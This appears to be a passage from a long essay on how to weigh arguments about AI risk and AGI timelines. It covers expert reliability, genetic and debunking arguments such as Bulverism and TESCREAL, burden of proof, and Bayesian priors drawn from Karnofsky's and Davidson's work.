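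These results support the claim that the model's abilities were real, but they don't show how much harm a general release would have done. They also make Anthropic's motives much less important. Suppose a listener initially gives a 5% probability to the claim that the model was far better at hacking than its predecessors. If Anthropic would probably have made this claim even if it were false, its word might raise the probability only to 10%. A tester with an *r* of 0.9 and an *a* of 0.1 has a likelihood ratio of 91, which would raise it from 5% to 83% even if the listener ignored what Anthropic said. These numbers are again invented, but any competent and fairly disinterested tester would have a similar effect. The warning may have been good marketing and still have been true.

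A government institute that tests AI models has interests of its own. It depends on companies for access to their models, and a body set up to study the dangers of AI has some reason to find them. Critics can still do more than accuse it of bias. If it reports that a model broke into simulated networks, they can ask whether those networks resembled real ones and whether the model would have succeeded against active defenders. Further tests can answer those questions, but they can't yet settle the claim that some future system will kill everyone, because no such system exists to test.

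## Arguments from psychology and origin

People can hold a belief for bad reasons without profiting from it. Many critics of those who worry about AI risk therefore accept that the worry is sincere, and attribute it to temperament, social circle or a need for religion. Those who worry, in turn, attribute scepticism to denial or fear of ridicule. These are genetic arguments, which judge a belief by its origin.

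### Ezekiel Bulver

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, called the bad version of this argument "Bulverism" in an essay from the early 1940s, which he read to the Oxford Socratic Club, according to SuperSummary's *God in the Dock*. Futility Closet (2023) reprints the main passage. In it, five-year-old Ezekiel Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he need never refute anybody, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain the error.

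The father is right about triangles, and though the mother may be right about why he was holding forth, his motive has no bearing on the geometry. Elsewhere in the essay Lewis imagines a man who has done his accounts and thinks he has a large balance at the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, other people have to do the sum themselves rather than study his state of mind. There is an error for psychology to explain only if their answer differs from his.

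Lewis remarked that everyone can play Bulver's game, and in the AI debate both sides do. Worriers say that sceptics can't bear to think about extinction, that researchers can't admit the danger without condemning their life's work, or, as Tegmark hinted about LeCun, that an employer's interests have shaped their opinions. There is some evidence that concern for status also plays a part. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation, Timnit Gebru recalls that when Musk first talked about AI as a kind of devil, many people in the field laughed. Researchers who expected to be laughed at would have kept quiet about any worries they had, so their silence in those years was poor evidence that AI was safe. But that doesn't show that AI was dangerous, and a sceptic who is afraid of ridicule may still have reasoned correctly.

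### When the origin of a belief matters

The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. A man who learns that his belief came from the pill, and that he would have it whoever had won, should stop relying on it until he has looked the battle up, even though the belief is true. Philosophers call arguments of this kind debunking arguments.

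If people would hold a belief whether or not it were true, its popularity is no evidence for it. A listener should then return to the probability they gave the belief before learning that it was popular, but go no lower, just as they should when an expert is discredited. Anyone who makes this argument also needs evidence that people would have held the belief even if it were false. Most of the explanations in the AI debate are only plausible stories about why they might have.

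One such story starts from the fact that people who fear AI often choose to work on AI safety. As the discussion of surveys showed, that choice alone could fill the field with worried people, so the number of worried safety researchers is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. But the choice doesn't explain why any of them is worried, just as a club's rule of admitting only people with red hair doesn't explain why any particular member has red hair. A safety researcher may have become worried by reading a good argument or a bad one, and a debunker has to show which.

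Some of the community's critics supply evidence that its members do change their minds. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent years among people working on existential risk and then turned against them, says in the Truthdig conversation that Yudkowsky at first looked forward to an explosion of machine intelligence and grew anxious about it in the early 2000s. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) describes a later reversal among the rationalists, the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays. They had hoped to train themselves to think much better than other people, but had given up by about 2017 because the training didn't work. Neither episode proves that their fear of AI is based on evidence, but people who believed only what suited them would be unlikely to have given up two such flattering ideas.

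### Who defers to whom about timelines

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive are easier to debunk, because many people take them from somebody else. Landau-Taylor complains that worriers rarely give concrete arguments for a date and more often cite the intuitions of technologists who happen to agree with them. He also finds that the movement's leading thinkers are less attached to early dates than its followers. The leaders think AGI is fairly likely to come soon and consider that reason enough to act, while the followers put confident numbers on it. He compares them to the early Christians, whose Apostles said nobody could know when Christ would return, while the mass of believers expected to live to see it.

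Landau-Taylor gives no figures, and he is a hostile source. But people can easily turn a "perhaps" into a "probably" as they pass it on, even if they are all honest. Suppose that Anna studies the question and concludes that AGI will arrive within ten years, and that her conclusion should count as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. A listener who started at 5% should move to 14%. Ben then adopts Anna's view, and Carla adopts Ben's. A newcomer who also starts at 5% and thinks all three reached their views independently will multiply 3 × 3 × 3 and end up at 59%. Anna can make the same mistake when she hears that two people she respects share her conclusion, although nobody has learned anything new about the question since she finished her study.

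Ben did nothing wrong by deferring to someone who had studied the question. The error is to count copied estimates as independent evidence, and the newcomer can avoid it by asking each person how much of the estimate is their own work and where the rest came from. Without Ben and Carla, the newcomer still has Anna's conclusion, with its ratio of 3. The fact that others copied her is no reason to expect AGI any later than she does. Sceptics who took from LeCun the view that language models are a dead end should likewise not be counted as independent evidence for it.

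### Cegłowski's outside argument

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk in Zagreb in October 2016 and published it as *Superintelligence* (2016) on his website, Idle Words. He asks his audience to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. Taking the inside view means asking how they know and weighing what they say. Someone who takes the outside view ignores what they say and looks at who they are and how they live. They live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so that person would conclude that they are a cult, even if they had an irrefutable answer to everything.

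Unlike Bulver, Cegłowski first offers eleven arguments on the merits. One is that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not talk his cat into a carrier. Cegłowski then asks how the belief changes the people who hold it. He describes an industry full of rich men who think they are Batman, and says that believers start to copy the scheming machine they fear.

Those complaints concern the belief's effects, and a true belief can have bad effects. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, says that nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security based on the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

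A better argument in the talk is that people who are easily persuaded learn very little from finding an argument convincing. When Cegłowski lived in Vermont, he often drove home at night listening to a radio show about conspiracies and the paranormal, and arrived convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites an essay by Scott Alexander, who later wrote the open letter to Pinker. As a young man, Alexander read one crackpot history after another and believed each of them, then noticed that they contradicted one another.

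Being convinced by a clever advocate can be weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose, hypothetically, that one strange movement in 200 is right about its central claim, and that a clever advocate can convince a certain listener 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The listener is then 1.5 times as likely to be convinced if the claim is true, so being convinced should raise their estimate that it is true from 0.5% to only 0.7%. If false claims convinced the listener just 5% of the time, the ratio would be 18 and the estimate should rise to about 8%.

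This is a sound reason for many people to distrust their own convictions about AI, including any based on the example of Hawking's cat. But the answer depends heavily on the figure of one in 200, and therefore on which movements resemble this one. MIRI replied that worry about AI looked fairly respectable even from outside, and in 2017 it could already name Hinton among the scientists who took the subject seriously. It also warned that anyone relying on the outside view will always reject people who are the first to do something, such as the Wright brothers.

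MIRI proposes testing objections by whether they work better against false claims than against true ones. Anyone can mock a clown for saying that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as for saying that 2 + 2 = 5, but pointing out that a claim implies 0 = 1 works only against the second. This is a good test, but the example makes it look easier to apply than it is, because everyone can check the arithmetic.

Cegłowski opens with a worry raised at Los Alamos before the first atomic test, that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists were able to check, and calculated that it wouldn't. He thinks nobody can do a similar calculation for machine minds, because the science of the mind is about as advanced as alchemy was in the seventeenth century. If he is right, listeners have to rely more on the outside view, but they should also be less confident in either direction. The alchemists would have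 looked like cranks from outside, yet as he points out, it turned out to be possible to make gold from other metals.

### The ideologies behind AGI

Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper in the journal First Monday offers a historical explanation of why so many organisations want to build AGI. It traces the goal to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the hope of using technology to go beyond human limits, and the other movements grew out of it. Longtermism gives great moral weight to the vast number of people who might live in the future. Gebru and Torres say that the movements share members, rich patrons and a preoccupation with IQ that goes back to the eugenicists. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*,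 they drew on the writings of the movements' leading figures, investigative reporting about the movements' money and histories of eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, adds that the builders of AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability.

This is a legitimate inquiry into where a goal came from. Whether anyone should build AGI is partly a question of values, so it is useful to know whose values made it a goal. Origins can matter to policy for the same reason. Haldar's *AI doomers will doom us* traces the worriers' readiness for drastic measures to longtermism and to Bostrom's estimate that 10⁵⁸ minds might one day exist. Someone who counts all those minds might accept enormous suffering today for a tiny reduction in the risk of losing them. Rejecting that way of counting removes this reason for drastic action, but protecting the eight billion people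 already alive is another.

An idea's origin is much weaker evidence about matters of fact. Gebru and Torres begin their history of eugenics with Francis Galton, who also introduced correlation into statistics. Researchers who look for racial bias in software use correlation every day.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It can't be very informative on the question of danger. Torres says in the Truthdig conversation that TESCREAL includes both "doomers" and accelerationists, who imagine much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Jaiswal lists Andreessen, who thinks the danger is imaginary, among its adherents. Ideas that both camps share can't explain why only one of them is afraid. They might explain why both expect AGI to be so powerful, but even that explanation fits some people badly, such as Hinton, whose alarm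 came from comparing backpropagation with the brain.

Gebru and Torres also argue that trying to build a system that is supposed to do everything is inherently unsafe, because nobody can design proper tests for it. This argument doesn't depend on the origins of the ideas they criticize, and many people who worry about AI risk would agree with it.

Other explanations of this kind are weaker. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records the suggestion that elites dwell on extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them "unless everyone else on the planet does first". That may well explain which dangers rich people think about, but it doesn't make extinction any less likely. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to Bulver. It treats existential risk as one of several "imagined threats", then argues that such fictions help to justify leaving control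 of AGI to a few people. The word "imagined" assumes what the paper would have to show. The paper also counts Hinton among the "cyberlibertarians", which is odd because he has repeatedly asked governments to regulate AI.

### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Cegłowski calls belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He says believers imagine a being with all the attributes of God, have to act immediately, and need money. He counts four ways they hope to live forever, one of which relies on backups kept by whoever runs our simulated universe. Gebru and Torres make the same comparison, and *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, repeats their point that the TESCREAL movements, like Christianity, set utopia against apocalypse.

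In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, Internet of Bugs bases a recent version of this argument on chaos theory. Differences too small to measure make the weather unpredictable more than a couple of weeks ahead, and humanity is far more complicated than the weather. Internet of Bugs concludes that no machine could foresee how people would respond to an attack, and that insisting a superintelligence would certainly win credits it with supernatural powers. This argument addresses the merits, and it is fair against anyone who claims certainty. But it doesn't show that the attack would fail, since a chess master can beat a beginner without predicting the beginner's moves.

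The rest of the essay is less careful. It guesses at motives, such as a need to justify the industry's spending, and tells readers never to debate the other side, advice that resembles a sect's. It also complains that the *AI 2027* forecasters just move the date when predictions fail. They did lengthen their timelines, but unlike most prophets, they also published a grading of their own predictions.

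The worriers reply that the resemblance to religion doesn't refute any premise of their argument. Cegłowski himself sets out those premises fairly, including that the brain is ordinary matter, that computers can become much faster and that a machine with goals of its own would improve itself. He readily accepts the first and disputes the last, but the likeness to the Book of Revelation doesn't help him with either. Landau-Taylor, who thinks the likeness is worth studying, says it has no direct bearing on whether the claim is true. MIRI observes that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that people can tell them apart by looking at the arguments and the results. With a future danger, people can examine only the arguments, because there are no results yet.

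The long record of failed prophecies is a reason to start with a low prior for new ones, but a weaker reason than it seems, because no historian could have recorded a prophecy of extinction that came true.

### Checking a community from outside

Critics can accept all this and still argue that a close-knit community needs more checking than it gets. *Whose Safety?* describes AI safety researchers as an "epistemic community" with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping funders, and objects that its members design their safety frameworks among themselves. People with so much in common are likely to overlook the same mistakes, so the objection is a good one whether or not AI is dangerous.

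Psychology and history can help outsiders decide which of a group's claims to check first, but describing the group's habits without checking its claims is Bulverism. If everyone in the group learned a premise from the same book, outsiders should examine that premise first. If members lose friends by dissenting, their silence about a weak step in the argument is little evidence that the step is sound. Economists could then test what people worried about AI assume about competition between companies, and security engineers could test what they assume about a machine's chances of escape.

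Anyone checking the rationalists' arguments also has to understand them. In *Book Review* (2019), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson praises the journalist Tom Chivers for being able to repeat the rationalists' reasoning correctly before attacking it, and for not treating them as "monkeys in a zoo". Aaronson expected critics to say that anyone so sympathetic must secretly be a rationalist. If that charge disqualified Chivers, no outsider could check the community, because those who reject its arguments may not have understood them and those who accept them would count as members. People worried about AI risk also shut out checkers when they assume that anyone who disagrees can't have read enough.

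Machine-learning researchers are also a community, with their own training, conferences and jokes about people who fear robots. Most respondents to Field's survey had at most heard of instrumental convergence, so an outsider from AI safety could usefully check their reasoning too.

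## Who must prove what about when AGI will arrive

Nobody can show when AGI will arrive, so people on both sides often say that the other side has to prove its case. A sceptic says that anyone who predicts AGI by 2030 must prove it, and that until somebody does, people should assume it won't happen. A worrier replies that nobody has shown it can't. Each assumes that their own view wins by default if the other side doesn't prove its case. Whether a view can win that way depends on what "burden of proof" means, and people use the phrase in several ways.

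### Burdens in conversation, in court and in probability

In conversation, anyone who asserts something should be ready to give reasons for it. *Burden Of Proof* (1998), a study of media debates about astrology, UFOs and the paranormal, says this duty normally falls on whoever challenges accepted opinion. Someone who says that 2 + 2 = 5, for example, has to argue for it. The rule is less helpful for AGI, because accepted opinion about when it will arrive differs between groups. A programmer who expects AGI by 2030 might not have to defend that view to people at an AI company but would have to defend it to relatives, even though the evidence is the same.

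*Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) describes the idea that in almost any reasoned discussion, one party must prove its claim or the opposing view wins by default. Courts do work this way. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) borrows an example from the legal scholar Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, B wants M to keep the money, and M will invest only if convinced that the property is profitable. If nobody argues either way, M keeps the money, as B wants, so A has the burden of persuasion. In a trial, this burden stays with the same party throughout. The standard of proof determines how heavy it is, from a preponderance of the evidence in most civil cases to proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones. The burden of production is lighter and can pass back and forth. A party who has it must offer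 some evidence on a point, or the judge can decide that point without the jury.

Courts need a rule for breaking ties because they have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, but nobody has to reach a verdict on when AGI will arrive. In 2007 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford called extending the legal burden of proof to ordinary discussion a "hasty transference". People in a discussion can become more or less confident without crossing any threshold. Walton and Macagno reply that conversations share the underlying structure of a trial, since a critic can't tell whether an argument is relevant without knowing what the speaker set out to prove. They are right about relevance, but knowing what a speaker set out to prove doesn't determine who wins if the speaker fails. A reader who hears a weak case for AGI by 2030 can raise their estimate of its probability from 5%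 to 6% without reaching a verdict.

The third kind of burden comes from a low prior probability. In *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) argue that believers in alien visits have to produce strong evidence because what scientists know about interstellar travel makes such visits very improbable. They call this the evidential burden and distinguish it from a prudential one, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong and matters when people have to act.

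Pigliucci and Boudry reject the popular rule that the burden of proof lies on whoever makes the positive claim. Anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one, for example by changing "AGI will arrive by 2030" to "the world will not remain without AGI until 2030". People who make negative claims also sometimes bear the burden. Historians no longer have to prove that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in their camps, so people who deny it have to make the case.

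Pigliucci and Boudry would take priors from the consensus of the relevant experts. This works for alien visits, where astronomers largely agree, but it works badly for AGI because AI researchers' answers to the AI Impacts survey put the date at 2042 or 2098, depending on how the question describes the milestone. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest in a footnote that when experts are silent, the burden arguably rests on whoever makes a new or interesting claim, but that could be almost anybody in this debate.

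### Claims that need support, and doubt that doesn't

"AGI by 2030 is likely" and "AGI by 2030 is nearly impossible" are both claims about the future, and both need reasons. Walton and Macagno call an exchange between two such claims a dispute. They call it a dissent when only one party has a claim to defend and the other merely doubts it. A sceptic who says "you haven't convinced me" is dissenting and doesn't have to prove anything, but one who says "it won't happen" has entered a dispute and must give reasons for that claim.

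The sociologist Marcello Truzzi made much the same point in 1987, in a passage quoted in *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*. He wrote that a true sceptic takes a claim to be "not proved rather than disproved" and so has no burden of proof, but that a critic who says there is evidence against the claim is making a claim too. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster quote the philosopher Bill Lycan, who similarly says that anyone who calls something impossible, when it isn't obviously so, "owes us an argument".

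Few people in the AI debate only doubt others' claims without making their own. On the podcast that Koçak and colleagues studied, optimists and pessimists used much the same mix of facts, forecasts and other premises once the researchers controlled for topic. If pessimists were making predictions and optimists were just waiting for proof, one would expect those mixes to differ more.

It is easy to slide from dissent to dispute without noticing. A worthless argument, like a discredited expert, should leave a listener's estimate where it was, at 5% for instance. Somebody who calls AGI by 2030 nearly impossible presumably means something like 0.1%, which is fifty times lower and needs a reason of its own. (If an able advocate has written a whole book and the case is still weak, that does count somewhat against the claim, because a true claim would probably have allowed a better book.)

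### What makes a claim extraordinary

Andreessen told Fridman that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, adapting a maxim that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. Pigliucci and Boudry accept the maxim but say that people who use it need criteria for deciding which claims are extraordinary. Bayes' rule suggests counting a claim as extraordinary if its prior odds are very low. The maxim is then true, because only evidence that is far more likely if the claim is true than if it is false can make such a claim probable.

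Evidence that is extraordinary in this sense can come from an everyday source. Any particular combination of lottery numbers has a chance of about 1 in 14 million, yet people rightly believe the combination printed in the newspaper. Suppose that the newspaper makes a mistake one day in a thousand and that any wrong combination is then equally likely. It would hardly ever print this combination unless it had come up, so the likelihood ratio is about 14 billion, and readers can be 99.9% sure. Now suppose that a friend with one ticket says she has won the jackpot, and that one loser in 10,000 would say so as a joke or a lie. The ratio is only 10,000, and the chance that she has won is about 1 in 1,400. Her claim is weaker evidence because losers have reasons to say they have won, while a careless printer has no reason to choose one wrong combination over another.

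People have announced that a great change was coming in many periods when no such change came. That is a fair reason for caution about predictions of AGI, as it is for any momentous prediction. Other reasons for calling AGI extraordinary are weaker. Unlike frequent alien visits from other stars, AGI doesn't require anyone to overcome a known physical obstacle. It is unfamiliar, but so is any large change to people who have lived through a quiet period. The economist Tyler Cowen, himself a critic of people who worry about AI, writes in The Free Press' *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives without truly radical technological change, in a bubble "outside of history".

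In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen asks how anyone would know they were getting into a danger zone, and complains that the only answer from people worried about AI is "You can't prove it won't happen!" If that were all they said, he would be right to object, because the same could be said of an invasion from Mars. His complaint has less force against predictions of when AGI will arrive, because those can be checked. By January 2031, people will know whether AGI arrived by the end of 2030, provided they have agreed on what counts as AGI.

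### Karnofsky's search for a prior

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky estimated that AI able to automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also looked for the prior that makes such predictions feel too wild. He suggested that when people find a claim too wild, they usually have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it improbable. For example, if a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, they think of all the start-ups that weren't. He then tried several such ways of looking at his own claim.

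One argument starts from Karnofsky's belief that this century had a 15–30% chance of being the most important in history. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on the definition, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and a century picked at random has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it may, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar argument in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, but counted people instead of centuries.

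Karnofsky replies that this century isn't a random one. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive today are among the very first. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people built the first programmable computers less than a hundred years ago. If humanity will found a lasting civilisation across the galaxy at some time in the next 1,000 centuries, the chance that it does so in this one is about 1 in 1,000. He admits that this is still roughly a hundred times lower than his own estimate.

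MacAskill's argument still holds in a weaker form. Many generations have had some reason to think their own time special, and people who look for signs of this usually find some, so the signs need to be better than those that misled earlier generations. But people often misuse the argument against predictions of AGI, when it is about the importance of the century. Karnofsky reached his figure by adding two further steps: an at least 50% chance that such AI would soon displace humans as the main force in world events, and an at least 50% chance that whatever replaced them could then build a stable galactic civilisation. Multiplying two-thirds by a half and a half gives about 17%. Someone could think the last step absurd and still expect AGI by 2060.

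Economic growth gives another prior. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and the kind of AI Karnofsky describes might push that to 100% or more. An economy doubles in 23 years at 3% annual growth, and in under three years at 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth. The world economy has never grown that fast, and growth in the richest countries was slowing when he wrote. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection and says it makes him doubt predictions that such AI will arrive by 2036.

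Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly sped up. One Open Philanthropy report extrapolated that trend and projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Its model fits the industrial revolution badly, and some economists see separate eras with different growth rates instead of one long acceleration. Tom Davidson concluded in a second report that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible. The economic prior therefore depends on whether one looks back two hundred years or ten thousand, and neither choice is obviously right.

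Karnofsky also considered the history of AI hype. He relied on Muehlhauser's finding that most of the excessive optimism came before 1973, and saw little reason in that history to hold today's careful estimates to a much higher standard.

### Davidson's rule for repeated failure

The most useful prior in the essay comes from another of Davidson's reports. He imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began and has since learned only how long people have been trying to build AGI, how much effort they have put in, and that they haven't yet succeeded. He then asks what this person should expect.

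The simplest answer uses an old piece of mathematics called the rule of succession. Suppose that AGI has the same unknown chance *p* of arriving in any year. Before the first year, let the probability density of *p* be *v*(1 − *p*)^(*v* − 1). If *v* is 1, every value of *p* is equally likely, and a larger *v* makes small values likelier. The chance of *k* failures in a row, averaged over all values of *p*, is

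∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*k* × *v*(1 − *p*)^(*v* − 1) d*p* = *v* / (*k* + *v*)

The chance of *n* failures is therefore *v*/(*n* + *v*), and the chance of *n* + *m* failures is *v*/(*n* + *m* + *v*). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years all fail, given that the first *n* did:

(*n* + *v*) / (*n* + *m* + *v*)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within the next *m* years:

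*m* / (*n* + *m* + *v*)

Researchers usually date the start of AI to 1956, so by 2021 there had been 65 years without AGI. For the 15 years to 2036, the formula gives a probability of 15/81, or 18.5%, if *v* is 1, and 15/379, or 4%, if *v* is 299. The two values reflect different opinions about how hard AGI looked at the start, because the chance of success in the first year is 1/(1 + *v*), which is one in two if *v* is 1 and one in 300 if *v* is 299.

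Sceptics often say that people have been trying to build AGI for decades without success. That is strong evidence against the view that AGI is easy, but very weak evidence against the view that it is hard. By the formula, in 1956 someone with a *v* of 1 would have given AGI a 94% chance of arriving within 15 years, and the failures since then have cut their estimate for a 15-year period to 18.5%. For someone with a *v* of 299, the estimate has fallen only from 4.8% to 4%.

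Davidson's figures allow for the rapid growth in researchers and computing power by counting effort instead of years. If the next 15 years contain as much effort as the previous 65, the two periods count equally, and the estimated chance of AGI rises. Counting effort also makes the start date matter less. Counting years from 10,000 years ago would make the estimate tiny, but counting effort from then would lower it much less, because nearly all the computing and most of the research have happened recently. Davidson's best guess was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

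Nobody can observe *v*, and a constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, so the method doesn't produce an objective prior. But it does show what a very low prior involves. A 0.1% chance of AGI over the same 15 years requires a *v* of about 14,900, which means believing in 1956 that a year's work had roughly a 1 in 15,000 chance of producing AGI. A sceptic may have a good reason to believe that, but needs to state it.

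### How much evidence each prior demands

Once there is a prior, the size of the burden is a matter of arithmetic. Going from 8% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of

(50/50) / (8/92) = 11.5

and going from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes

(15/85) / (1/999) = 176

The first is roughly what the reliability formula gave for a single expert who rarely raises alarms. The second is a lot to ask. The next table compares Davidson's best guesses with Karnofsky's estimates.

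| Arrival by | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's estimate | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | more than 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | about two-thirds | 8 |

Davidson's figures are for AGI, and Karnofsky's kind of AI might come sooner, so the true ratios may be a little lower.

The same formula can test the two claims about 2030. By 2026, attempts to build AGI had failed for 70 years, and four years remained until 2030. The prior probability of AGI by 2030 is then 5.3% if *v* is 1 and 1.1% if *v* is 299.

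| Starting from | Ratio needed for "likely" (50%) | Ratio needed for "nearly impossible" (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 18 | 1/56 |
| 1.1% | 92 | 1/11 |

A likelihood ratio below 1 is evidence against the claim, and a ratio of 1/56 is as strong against it as a ratio of 56 is for it. Someone who starts by giving AGI by 2030 a 5.3% probability therefore needs stronger evidence to call it nearly impossible than to call it likely.

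Two people can also agree about all the evidence and still disagree about AGI because they started with different priors. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises one person's probability from 8% to 63% and another's from 0.1% to 2%, and both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. If the second person tells the first that the burden of proof is on believers in AGI, they are only reporting a low prior, and it is more useful to ask where that prior came from.

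Karnofsky chose which priors to try and, as he disclosed, three of the four bodies of work he relied on came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Grilo and Holm (2022) critiqued a companion essay with the same forecasts. They found the forecasts reasonable, but objected that he defined transformative AI too vaguely to test and didn't say how much weight he gave each source. They also noted that six of the nine pieces he cited were Open Philanthropy's.

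Their check was less strict than it looks. They fitted curves to three numerical forecasts and got a range of 11% to 42% for 2060, which doesn't include his 50%. They excused this by arguing that two of the three sources gave about 50% and deserved more weight. When they combined the three, they gave more weight to forecasts that varied less, which left Davidson's report with 5% of the total. That penalises a forecast for including the possibility that AGI is centuries away. It also averages the prior with the other forecasts, when it should be the starting point that other evidence updates.

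Karnofsky tried to put a burden on the sceptics as well. In a 2022 message that Cowen printed on his blog as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, he said he couldn't see how anyone put the probability of transformative AI this century below about one in three. But Davidson's prior, by his best guess, was 20% by 2100, and the remaining evidence would have to double the odds to raise that to one in three. Someone who started from Davidson's prior and thought the evidence slightly weaker than that would end up below one in three. This is an ordinary disagreement about evidence and hardly needs a special explanation.

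### When absence of evidence counts

Karnofsky also says in his message that specific arguments for a date after 2100 are close to nonexistent. This is an argument from ignorance, like the sceptic's complaint that nobody has proved AGI is near. Neither is fallacious just because of its form. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, but that others of the same form are perfectly good.

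*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares two arguments from ignorance. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a bad argument, but "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" may be a good one. The difference lies mostly in how good the search was. Suppose a test catches 90% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio of a clean result, for toxic against safe drugs, is then 0.10/0.95, which cuts a 50% suspicion of toxicity to about 10%. If the test catches only 10% of toxic drugs, the ratio is 0.90/0.95, and the suspicion falls only to about 49%. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) explains the weakness of the ghost argument in the same way. People doubt that any test could detect a ghost, and they already thought ghosts improbable.

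Ordinary people seem to reason roughly like this. In one experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments that something was the case averaged 4.53, only slightly higher than the 4.27 for arguments that it wasn't. Replacing an unreliable source with a reliable one raised the average from 3.21 to 5.58.

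Hahn and colleagues also ask when a lack of denials can support a positive claim. Someone organising a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This shows that Smith is coming if everybody has answered the invitation, but it is worthless if nobody has. Karnofsky's inbox was closer to the second case, because people who think AGI is centuries away seldom spend years writing about it. There would be few detailed arguments for a late date even if a late date were right. "Nobody has proved that AGI by 2030 is impossible" is a weak argument for a similar reason, since such a proof would be very hard to produce even if AGI were decades off.

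The same test applies to the evidence that sceptics say is missing. When Karnofsky wrote, AI hadn't visibly sped up economic growth. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of seeing faster growth already was 20% if AGI was ten years away and 5% otherwise. The likelihood ratio for not seeing it is then 0.80/0.95, which lowers a 20% estimate that AGI is ten years away to 17%. Five years without any improvement in AI systems would be much stronger evidence against that timeline. If the chance of that was 5% with AGI ten years away and 50% otherwise, the ratio would be 0.1, and the estimate would fall from 20% to 2.4%. But the systems did improve, and on the same numbers the ratio for improvement is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, so it is only weak evidence against the sceptics, most of whom also expected it.

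### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

Cowen's objection to the worriers is that nobody can see that far ahead. In his March 2023 essay, which The Free Press reprinted, he argued that people living through earlier upheavals, such as the spread of printing, could not have foreseen the results, and that a chain of reasoning about AI is no better a guide. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he thinks the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too ready to give the state power to reduce a risk that is far from certain. He has asked them for a formal model like those climate scientists publish, so that critics can see which assumptions produce the result. He was discussing the danger from AI, but people make the same demand about predictions of when AGI will arrive.

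Scott Alexander replied within days, accusing Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He wrote that if astronomers saw an alien starship approaching, nobody would know what to expect, but that would be no reason to relax.

People do commit this fallacy, but it isn't quite what Cowen said. He recommended an agnosticism in which every specific scenario is unlikely, including the pleasant ones, and he thought the results of halting AI were just as hard to foresee. His position is consistent, but its weakness is that how unlikely a scenario is depends on how one divides up the future. If there are a hundred equally likely scenarios and one ends in extinction, the risk is 1%. If forty end in extinction by different routes, the risk is 40%, although each scenario is still unlikely. Someone who is agnostic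 about the details still doesn't know how many scenarios end in extinction. The same is true of people worried about AI who say "we have no idea, so call it 50%", because they have no basis for that number either. Applied to dates, this reasoning is a much stronger objection to confidence in a particular year than to the claim that AGI will arrive at some time this century.

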